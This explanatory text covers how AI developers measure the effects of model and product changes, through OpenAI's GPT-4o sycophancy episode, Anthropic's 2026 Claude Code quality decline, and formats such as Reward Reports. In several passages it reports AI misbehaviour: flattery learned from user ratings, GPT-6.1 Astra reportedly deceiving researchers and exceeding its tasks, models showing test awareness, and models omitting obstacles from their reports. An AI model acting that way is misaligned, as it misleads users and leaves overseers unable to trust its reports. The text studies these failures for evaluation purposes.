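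The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, because thumbs ratings had become a reward signal and were among the results the test compared. If the model had learned to win approval by agreeing with people, this fault would have raised its score. Usage figures have a similar problem, since someone who comes to depend on a chatbot uses it more.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That might help the man who resigned, if regret lowered his later ratings. It would do less for someone who has withdrawn from friends and is satisfied with talking to the chatbot.

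### No earlier value to compare with

People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But that research had not become part of the release process, and no release test tracked sycophancy.

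OpenAI had a standard but no baseline, so nobody could report, for example, that the old version flattered users in 5% of replies and the new one in 15%. With such numbers, the testers who felt that something was off could have pointed to a measured change, and OpenAI would not have had to weigh their impressions against everyone else's data. The expectation that the update would be subtle didn't help either, because it included no quantity that anyone could check.

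Through monitoring after release, OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days. The large change and enormous number of users made it easier to detect. A rise from 5% to 6% might have gone unnoticed, and several such rises in successive updates could have added up to the same result.

### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems, if necessary on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests looked good.

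The first published measurements came in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a document about the model's safety tests released with the model. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ones, the latest GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model had 0.052, a fall of 64% (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real traffic, using a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

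The two methods roughly agree, which is some reason to trust the fixed test. This time the A/B test measured the behaviour as well as whether people liked it. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the published results, they would all leave out any kind of flattery it fails to detect. The system card also has no score for the version withdrawn in April, so it can't show how far that version departed from normal.

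OpenAI soon had a use for its new baseline, when it changed GPT-5's personality. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an announcement that GPT-5 would become warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". According to the announcement, internal tests found no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, a comparison OpenAI could not have made in April, before it had the baseline. But the announcement included no figures, and the user who quoted it complained that "Great question!" was now turning up where it hadn't before.

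In October 2025, OpenAI published broader estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, after working with more than 170 clinicians to change how GPT-5 responds to people in distress. The table separates OpenAI's measurements in real traffic from those on test conversations. The test-set column is calculated from the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard, which rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

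| Area | Weekly users showing possible signs (real traffic) | Fall in undesired replies (real traffic) | Fall in undesired replies (automated test set) | Fall in undesired replies (clinicians rating test conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related emergencies | 0.07% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

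The first two columns show the new GPT-5's reductions relative to the August 2025 version. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so their lower figures don't contradict the others. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

The baselines for two of the test sets, mental health and emotional reliance, are unusual because the tests did not exist when the August version launched. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company ran them on the old model later. This method is sound, since a stored model can be tested at any time. But OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score low. That may be why the improvement on these two sets looks larger than the improvement in real traffic.

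These small percentages represent many people. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, about 560,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million would express suicidal intent and 1.2 million would show heightened attachment.

These are rough estimates, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them considerably. As in screening for a rare disease, false positives can make up much of the total. If 500 people in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the others (0.03%) gives a raw rate of 0.07%. A new detector that finds the same 400 but wrongly flags 600 gives a rate of 0.10%, although no user has changed. OpenAI expects to keep revising its definitions and methods, and cautions that future figures may not be directly comparable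 with these. The current figures are therefore a weak baseline unless OpenAI runs the old and new methods side by side for a time.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT makes distress more or less common, because some of any 800 million people will be in distress in a given week and there is no comparison group. They do help explain why a small A/B test is likely to miss such harm. At a rate of 0.07%, a group of 10,000 users would contain about 7 people with signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance, and it would barely change the group's average satisfaction.

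### Tests and release decisions in 2026

OpenAI also announced in October 2025 that it would test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers both, with more demanding tests. The model now holds a long conversation with a simulated user who responds to what it writes, and the test checks every reply, whereas earlier models answered only the last message in a fixed dialogue. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The test cases are hard, and OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The system card's sections on safety, health and alignment have no separate heading for sycophancy, so a reader can't readily continue the series of sycophancy figures that began with 0.145 and 0.052.

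Other tests cover a wider range of situations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test set, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. By October 2026 it was part of the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an independent evaluation of 77 model variants from several companies, based on more than 50,000 conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes had trouble with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. The users in these conversations were simulated, although OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic.

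For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also produced something close to a written forecast. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had the old and new models each redo the final turn, leaving the earlier conversation unchanged. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 tasks with the old model (0.135%) and 34 with the new one (0.063%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

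The forecast has limits, several of which OpenAI points out. Its employees' tasks differ from its customers'. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the runs, against 2.8% for the old model, though the gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded those runs. Because the earlier conversation is fixed, the method can't show how people change their behaviour over weeks of using a model, which was part of what OpenAI overlooked in April 2025. Still, the forecast rate of 0.063% is specific enough that later monitoring could show it to be wrong.

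OpenAI has since cancelled a release because of behavioural tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The launch had been due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

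Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits OpenAI's promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason not to launch. The decision was probably easier than the one in April 2025 because this time the tests showed a problem. OpenAI also promised to hold a model back when the tests look good and only the experts are uneasy, and this decision doesn't show whether it would do so.

A developer may release a model despite bad results on some tests, and reduce the fault's effects by changing the system around the model. In November 2026 OpenAI launched two more models, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released them with extra instructions in Codex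 that substantially reduce these omissions.

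## Claude Code's loss of quality in spring 2026

A product can also get worse while its model stays the same. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets a Claude model read and edit a developer's files and run commands. The software around the model, called the *harness*, controls the model's standing instructions, how much of its earlier work it keeps and how long it reasons before acting. In March and April 2026, changes to the harness made Claude Code worse for many users.

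By 14 April, Fortune (2026) was reporting complaints that Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made mistakes on complex work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes, the first made seven weeks earlier. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that during those weeks users had assumed the fault was their own. Some users told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

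Anthropic found no fault in the models or in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls them. A developer who tested the same model through the API, with the reasoning effort set to high, would therefore have found no decline.

### Three changes and the tests they passed

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Internal evaluations: slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits on most tasks |
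| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to a session | Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies from the new Opus 4.7 | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations: no decline |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it replies. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. After more complaints, the company made high the default again.

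Anthropic had measured this loss in advance, so its forecast was not obviously wrong. But the company misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed. An average over many tasks may also have understated the loss for developers working on difficult tasks, who probably gain the most from extra reasoning.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. A cache stores the processed conversation to make follow-up requests cheaper, but drops it if the session sits idle. Anthropic planned to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, since the conversation would need processing again anyway. The bug cleared reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model had only its latest block instead of everything since the user's return. Users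 saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

Each clearing also caused another cache miss, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. The change was meant to save processing. If the team had recorded how much processing it expected per turn in resumed sessions, and then checked, it would probably have seen processing rise when it should have fallen, and so found the bug without testing coding quality.

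Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It describes idle sessions as a corner case. However, Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post, reported having 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in new ones.

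The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls (the model's requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a command) to 25 words, and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time (*ablation*) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) repeats a user's claim that brevity instructions were still in the prompt afterwards. Both accounts may be right, because the user quoted wording such as "short and concise" rather than the numerical limits that Anthropic removed.

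According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. If the changes caused all of the decline, quality should have recovered that week for anyone who had installed the update. A daily score going back to February would have let Anthropic check this.

### Why a 3% drop is hard to detect

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop, give its size or specify whether 3% means percentage points. Suppose it does, and that Claude Code normally passes 70% of a set of coding tasks. If a team runs the old version on 500 tasks and the new version on another 500, the *standard error* of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is

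√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 points. Two equally good versions would differ by more than this about one time in three. If the new version really were 3 points worse, the usual significance test would detect it less than one time in five.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. For a 3-point drop, the number of tasks needed for each version is

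n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. If Anthropic meant 3% of the original score, the drop would be 2.1 points and the test would need about 7,500 tasks. So "no regressions" in a few hundred tasks would have been weak evidence that the brevity instruction was safe.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes the test more sensitive. Some tasks are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and this variation cancels out when each task is compared with itself. Take these invented results for 1,000 tasks:

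| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 635 | 65 | 700 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 265 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

If the scores of 70% and 67% came from separate sets of tasks, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about one time in seven. The paired method, McNemar's test, uses only the 100 tasks whose results flipped and leaves out the 900 on which the versions agree. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur fewer than four times in 1,000.

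Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have damaged it. They could confidently detect drops as small as 0.3%. They also recommend removing tasks that are unlikely to flip, because these add cost but no information about a decline. Doing so cut one large benchmark by almost half and kept most of the tasks that flipped.

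Pairing helps more when fewer tasks flip. If 10% of tasks flip, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 tasks instead of 3,700. If 30% flip, it takes about 2,600. Coding agents may be closer to 30%, because they can take a different route each time they attempt a task. A task that an agent solves half the time will flip in half of all pairs of runs, even if nothing has changed.

Repeating each task reduces this kind of noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The paper also recommends paired comparisons and calculating statistical power in advance. Miller worked at Anthropic, so these methods were known inside the company well before 2026, but it is unclear whether the Claude Code team used them.

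Adding evaluations makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Anthropic found its drop on one evaluation from a broad set, so it could have been due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Removing the instruction had little downside, which justified acting on imperfect evidence. A team can also check its error margins by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

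Outsiders who monitor Claude Code also need many tasks to detect a small drop, and they have less money to run them. The company Marginlab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a coding benchmark. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a score from 50 tasks has to change by about 13.8 points to count as significant, compared with 2.3 points for a score from 1,400 tasks. In early 2026, qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* pointed to a significant drop of about 4% on this tracker over the past month. In the online discussion, a co-creator of the related benchmark SWE-bench advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. Thariq, of the Claude Code team, replied that a harness bug had gone live on 26 January and that Anthropic had removed it on 28 January. But a two-day bug would have to cut the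 score by 60 points on those days to lower a 30-day average by 4, so it probably wasn't the whole explanation. Anyone keeping a daily score also needs a way to tell a lasting shift from ordinary variation, such as the control charts that hospitals use.

### A customer's own baseline

In early April, Stella Laurenzo filed a complaint on GitHub with an analysis of one team's Claude Code logs. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data work to Ben Vanik. The analysis, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session logs and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

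| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |
| 24 March to 1 April | 1.6 to 2.0 (weekly figures) | not reported | 11.4 |

These are better measures than a general impression that Claude had become lazy. They come from logs of real work, so they reflect the system in use, unlike Anthropic's fixed evaluations. An agent that edits files without reading them is more likely to break the surrounding code, and users usually interrupt because they have seen something go wrong.

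However, the baseline period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two periods. That total is implied by its 72 edits to unread files, which made up 6.2% of all edits. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so nobody could extend the baseline backwards. The baseline average of 6.6 reads per edit also doesn't describe a stable state, because the weekly figures were already falling during the period, from 21.8 to 6.3 to 5.2.

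The data also come from one team whose way of working changed. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March it ran five to ten or more. After 8 March it went back to closely supervised single sessions, and people probably interrupt more often when they watch more closely. None of the measures shows directly whether the finished code was correct.

Some of the largest contrasts are weak evidence for other reasons. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the team had apparently not needed or written it before then. The analysis also reports 80 times as many API requests in March as in February, but the February count is probably incomplete. It totals 1,498 requests, while the edit figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February alone, and more than ten tool calls per request is hard to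 believe.

Claude wrote the analysis, and its conclusions are firmer than the data allow. For example, Claude inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to demand, partly because the amount of reasoning varied by hour of the day. But the hour with the most reasoning had only 13 samples.

The timing is the main obstacle to linking the logs to Anthropic's explanation. Reads per edit had dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change Anthropic named. The logs stop on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the caching bug and none of the brevity instruction. At most two of Anthropic's three causes could therefore have affected these sessions, although InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched the three causes closely.

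Before Anthropic published its own account, Boris Cherny of its Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, responded to the claim that the decline coincided with the hiding of Claude's reasoning. Cherny wrote that the setting that hid the reasoning only removed it from the display and did not reduce it. The stored logs then lacked the reasoning too, so Claude may have wrongly concluded that it had not taken place.

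This addresses only part of the complaint. The analysis also estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, which had a correlation of 0.971 with the true length where both were available. The estimate had fallen by 67% by late February, before Anthropic began hiding any reasoning. Cherny offered two possible reasons. One was the lower default effort, but the post dates that change to 3 March, too late to explain a drop in February. The other was adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. Anthropic made that the default on 9 February, which fits the logs better than the date of any of the three changes in the April account.

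Cherny later read five conversations submitted by another user, all run at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking seemed to allow too little reasoning on some turns, and suggested turning it off while the team investigated. One developer reported a huge improvement from doing so, but the user who submitted the conversations still got poor results. Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

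### The promise of September 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs the company's models. One fault, which began on 5 August 2025, initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

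When only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, even a severe fault barely changes the average. If each test task took one request and every misrouted request failed, a 70% pass rate would fall to 69.4%, and by the formula above, a test would need roughly 100,000 tasks per version to detect the drop. With 16% misrouted, fewer than 300 tasks per version would be enough, provided the test ran during that hour. Comparing results by type of server would have exposed the fault much sooner.

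Another of the 2025 faults resembles the thermometer problem. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for an error in how its software chose the next word. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had masked.

Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch these faults. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a final score can miss them, and that Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously "on true production systems", which serve real users.

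Six months later, when reports about Claude Code began to arrive, Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The company doesn't say whether it was running continuous evaluations by then, or what they measured. It may have kept its promise and still missed these faults, because it made the promise in response to server errors and these faults were in the product. An evaluation that opens a new session and finishes in ten minutes never reaches the one-hour idle threshold, however often it runs. An evaluation that sets the reasoning effort itself would miss a change in the default.

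Both times, Anthropic first learned of the problem from users and struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. OpenAI recognised the fault in its ChatGPT update within about three days, but that update reached everyone almost at once. Anthropic's 2026 changes affected different users on different schedules, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

### Gradual rollout and the new safeguards

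In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would also get a soak period and a gradual rollout.

In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users and widens the release in stages if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is a minimum wait at a stage, which gives slow problems time to appear. Users who don't yet have the change can serve as a comparison group, especially if the company chooses at random who receives it first. Comparing the two groups removes much of the uncertainty in the customer's log analysis, because both are working in the same weeks.

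The method still depends on what the company measures and in which sessions. Suppose users interrupt Claude in 10% of sessions, 5% of sessions are resumed after an hour idle, and a bug doubles the interruption rate in resumed sessions to 20%. The rate across all sessions would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 58,000 sessions in each group, compared with about 200 in each if the team looked only at resumed sessions. The caching change was meant for resumed sessions, so they were the obvious ones to check.

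Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, but that August's faults still got through. The new promise also applies only when somebody recognises that a change might reduce intelligence. The team had presented the caching change as an efficiency improvement, so a similar change could still go out without the extra checks.

Later evidence on the safeguards mostly concerns code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes roughly 90% of the product's code and that, according to Anthropic, nobody has a complete mental picture of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team also acknowledged that it still lacked one of its intended controls.

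Better review might have stopped the caching bug. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, however, and a reviewer that flagged every change would also have found this bug. Code review would have helped little with the lower effort setting or the brevity instruction, because in both cases the software did what its developers intended.

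## Two formats for writing down expected effects

To save processing, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled idle sessions. A written estimate of the saving would probably have exposed the bug. A *model card*, the short document that many developers publish with a model, has no obvious place for such an estimate.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A card has sections for the model's type and version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its test data and results, and factors that may affect those results. Developers already have most of this information at release. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to write cards from the material in a model's repository. Considerably more sections are empty when that material doesn't include the model's research paper. The repository would rarely include expected effects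 on a particular workplace, because developers often don't know where people will use the model.

Developers also cover technical matters more fully than anything else. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examines 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Many mentioned limitations, bias or safety tests, but few went into depth. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, found that limitations sections were among the longest. Both findings can be true, because the 2024 study measured length only where developers had filled the section in, and a long section can still be vague.

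### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) argues that issuing a new model card with every version would not be enough, because a card doesn't record what the designers expected from their choices or what evidence would prove them wrong. It proposes a *Reward Report*, which designers start before deployment and revise as they learn how the system behaves. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) had already outlined the idea, partly as a tool for regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups.

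Public agencies sometimes carry out an *algorithmic impact assessment* before they develop or buy a system. The idea comes from environmental impact assessment, in which a developer predicts the effects of a project, such as a road, before building it. But a Reward Report continues after deployment, so designers can compare the predicted effects with what happened.

The format takes its name from the reward signal in reinforcement learning, but it also suits systems that people update by hand. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that designers should document:

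- *Control feedback* is the system's reaction to its present situation. A chatbot reads the conversation so far and chooses the next word, using a rule that stays the same.
- *Behaviour feedback* changes the rule. Developers collect users' ratings and retrain the chatbot on them, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update.
- *Exogenous feedback* changes the world around the system. If people start asking chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine, web search changes, and the chatbot then works in a different setting from the one its developers tested.

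Exogenous feedback is drift that the system itself helps to cause. When an accounts office uses its baseline to estimate the model's effect, it should include changes that arise because suppliers reword their invoices to get them past the model. It should try to remove the influence of unrelated changes, such as a supplier's redesign of its invoices.

The template has six sections. Expectations and later observations both appear in several of them.

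| Section | Main contents | Expected effects | Later observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contact | None | None |
| Optimization intent | Goal, measures in the reward, other measures to watch, known failures | What the designers hope to gain over a simpler approach | Newly discovered failures |
| Institutional interface | Agencies, people with a stake, ways to contest a decision | How people's roles may change | How they did change |
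| Implementation | Reward, data, algorithm, limitations | Hypothesised effects on the system's surroundings | Gaps between hypothesis and result |
| Evaluation | Tests before release and the standards to meet | How far the tests should predict real performance | Unexpected behaviour |
| System maintenance | Review schedule, events that trigger an update, changelog | Thresholds for action | Each change, its date and the reason for it |

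None of these fields requires a number. The paper's clearest instruction to record a forecast is in one of its examples, a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The advice, in the changelog field, is for designers to write down how they expect the system to behave after each scheduled change and to revisit those expectations at the next update.

### A traffic controller and its changelog

Another of the paper's examples imagines a controller for a motorway exit in California, based on a real simulation tool called Project Flow. The controller sends speed and lane advice to connected self-driving cars, whose steadier driving should smooth out stop-and-go traffic behind them. At each moment *t*, the controller earns the reward

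r(t) = v_des − |v_des − v(t)| − α Σ max(h_max − h_i(t), 0)

where v(t) is the traffic's speed and v_des is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. For each connected car *i*, h_i is the time gap to the vehicle ahead. A gap shorter than h_max, one second, incurs a penalty with weight α = 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two connected cars each follow half a second behind another vehicle, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 19.9. The formula contains nothing about the type of vehicle or about the streets beyond the exit.

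The invented changelog covers eight months.

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 | Simulation results only | Designers draft the report |
| 1 January 2021 | Trial begins on the real road | Agencies agree to meet, and to retrain the controller, about every six weeks |
| 14 February | Performance falls short of the simulation's prediction | Designers lengthen the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain |
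| 1 April | Controller behaves differently around diesel vehicles and holds them back | Officials start tracking diesel traffic but change nothing else, as accidents and driver complaints have not risen |
| 15 May | Diesel traffic at the exit has declined significantly | None |
| 12 June | Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets | Officials call an emergency meeting and set up a task force |

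In February the designers had a forecast for the average reward. The actual average was lower, which prompted a technical review within six weeks of the launch. For diesel vehicles they had a measure but no expected value or threshold. The report left the agencies to agree later on what counted as a "significant" shift, so when officials noted a significant decline in May, nobody had to act on it. The complaints arrived ten weeks after officials first recorded the problem.

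The measures also hid the harm because they all covered only the controlled road. The report treats lower congestion there as an improvement, so diesel vehicles that left for residential streets would have improved the congestion figure. In June, however, officials used the changelog to trace the complaints to the controller.

The report's baseline is the average state of traffic around the exit before the controller was introduced, and the simulation used traffic figures from 2019. In a real deployment, officials would have had to ask whether those pre-pandemic figures still described the road in early 2021.

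The deployment is imaginary, so this example can show only how the format might work. The BlenderBot 3 report covers a real product, but its writers compiled it after the launch, from Meta's public documents and correspondence with the designers. They left two fields blank, one on how Meta measured the reward and one on engineering details that strongly affect performance. They could not find out how often Meta planned to retrain the model, and by January 2023 they had no updates to log. A report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, reconstructs its changelog from a published history of the project. None of these three reports contains a forecast that a team wrote before a real deployment and checked afterwards.

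The BlenderBot 3 report shows the value of a required field on whether the evidence is valid. Users gave the largest version a positive reaction only 4% of the time and marked its replies off-topic about 1% of the time. The report warns that people may react only to exceptional replies, so the chatbot could be much worse than the 1% implies. A team that recorded 1% as its baseline without this warning would mostly be measuring how often users give feedback.

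Gilbert and colleagues keep the reports in a public repository and invite others to contribute. Their own examples can't establish whether a busy product team would keep a report up to date for years.

### The theory of change

Evaluators of public programmes use a different format, the *theory of change*, which sets out step by step how a programme should produce its results. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) applies the method to AI in the UK government. The guidance supplements HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the government's general guide to evaluation, which recommends writing down the assumptions between the steps and how strong the evidence is for each assumption.

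The guidance's hypothetical examples include a grant scheme for people who invest in cutting their greenhouse gas emissions. Applicants send photographs as evidence, and an AI system flags possible fraud, such as two applications that show the same installation. Grant officers then decide. Frontier Economics gives a simplified chain for this example, and the table adds plausible inputs and assumptions.

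| Step | In the grant scheme | Assumption behind the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The AI system and the officers' time | Officers have access to the system and know how to use it |
| Activity | Officers use it to assess applications | The system works on the photographs people actually send |
| Output | The system identifies duplicate images and unusual patterns | Officers investigate a flag before rejecting an application |
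| Outcome | Officers correctly reject a larger share of applications | The money saved goes to eligible applicants |
| Impact | Less funding goes to ineligible applicants, and the scheme achieves more | |

Beside the chain, the evaluators write down an unintended effect, that officers may rely too heavily on the flags and reject more people who deserve a grant. To find such risks, Frontier Economics suggests a *pre-mortem*, a meeting in which people assume that the project has failed and propose reasons why. HM Treasury recommends a "negative programme theory", a list of reasons why each step might not happen. In either exercise, a clerk at the accounts office who knew the payment schedule could have pointed out that the model's flags would arrive too late.

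Frontier Economics defines a baseline as the situation before roll-out, and recommends planning for it early. Evaluators should decide how they will use each figure, check what existing records contain, and add new measures to the old process before the AI system replaces it. They should also describe the old process precisely, so that readers know what the new system is being compared with. They need to time the baseline carefully, because people may change their behaviour in anticipation of a new system. For some AI systems there is no earlier activity to measure, and for others the earlier work was too subjective to measure easily.

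In the grant scheme, nobody knows how many fraudulent applications officers would accept without the system, so the evaluators randomly choose which officers may use it and compare the two groups. In the invented results, each group assesses about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10% and the others reject 5%, a difference of 1,000 applications. Rejected applicants appeal at the same rate in both groups, and the same share win. Frontier Economics concludes that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

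That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose officers with the system and officers without it each decide 20,000 applications, and 5% of rejected applicants in each group win an appeal. If the officers without the system reject 1,000 applicants and those with it reject 2,000, then 50 people win an appeal in the first group and 100 in the second. The system has doubled the share of applicants known to have wrongly lost a grant, from 0.25% to 0.5%. The true numbers are probably higher, because some people who deserve a grant won't appeal. The system may still be worthwhile, as most of the extra rejections could be correct. But the evaluators had asked whether it would increase the proportion of *applications* that officers wrongly reject, and then measured successful appeals as a proportion of *rejections*. In a footnote, Frontier Economics suggests a more direct check, in which a separate group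 of people re-examines the decisions.

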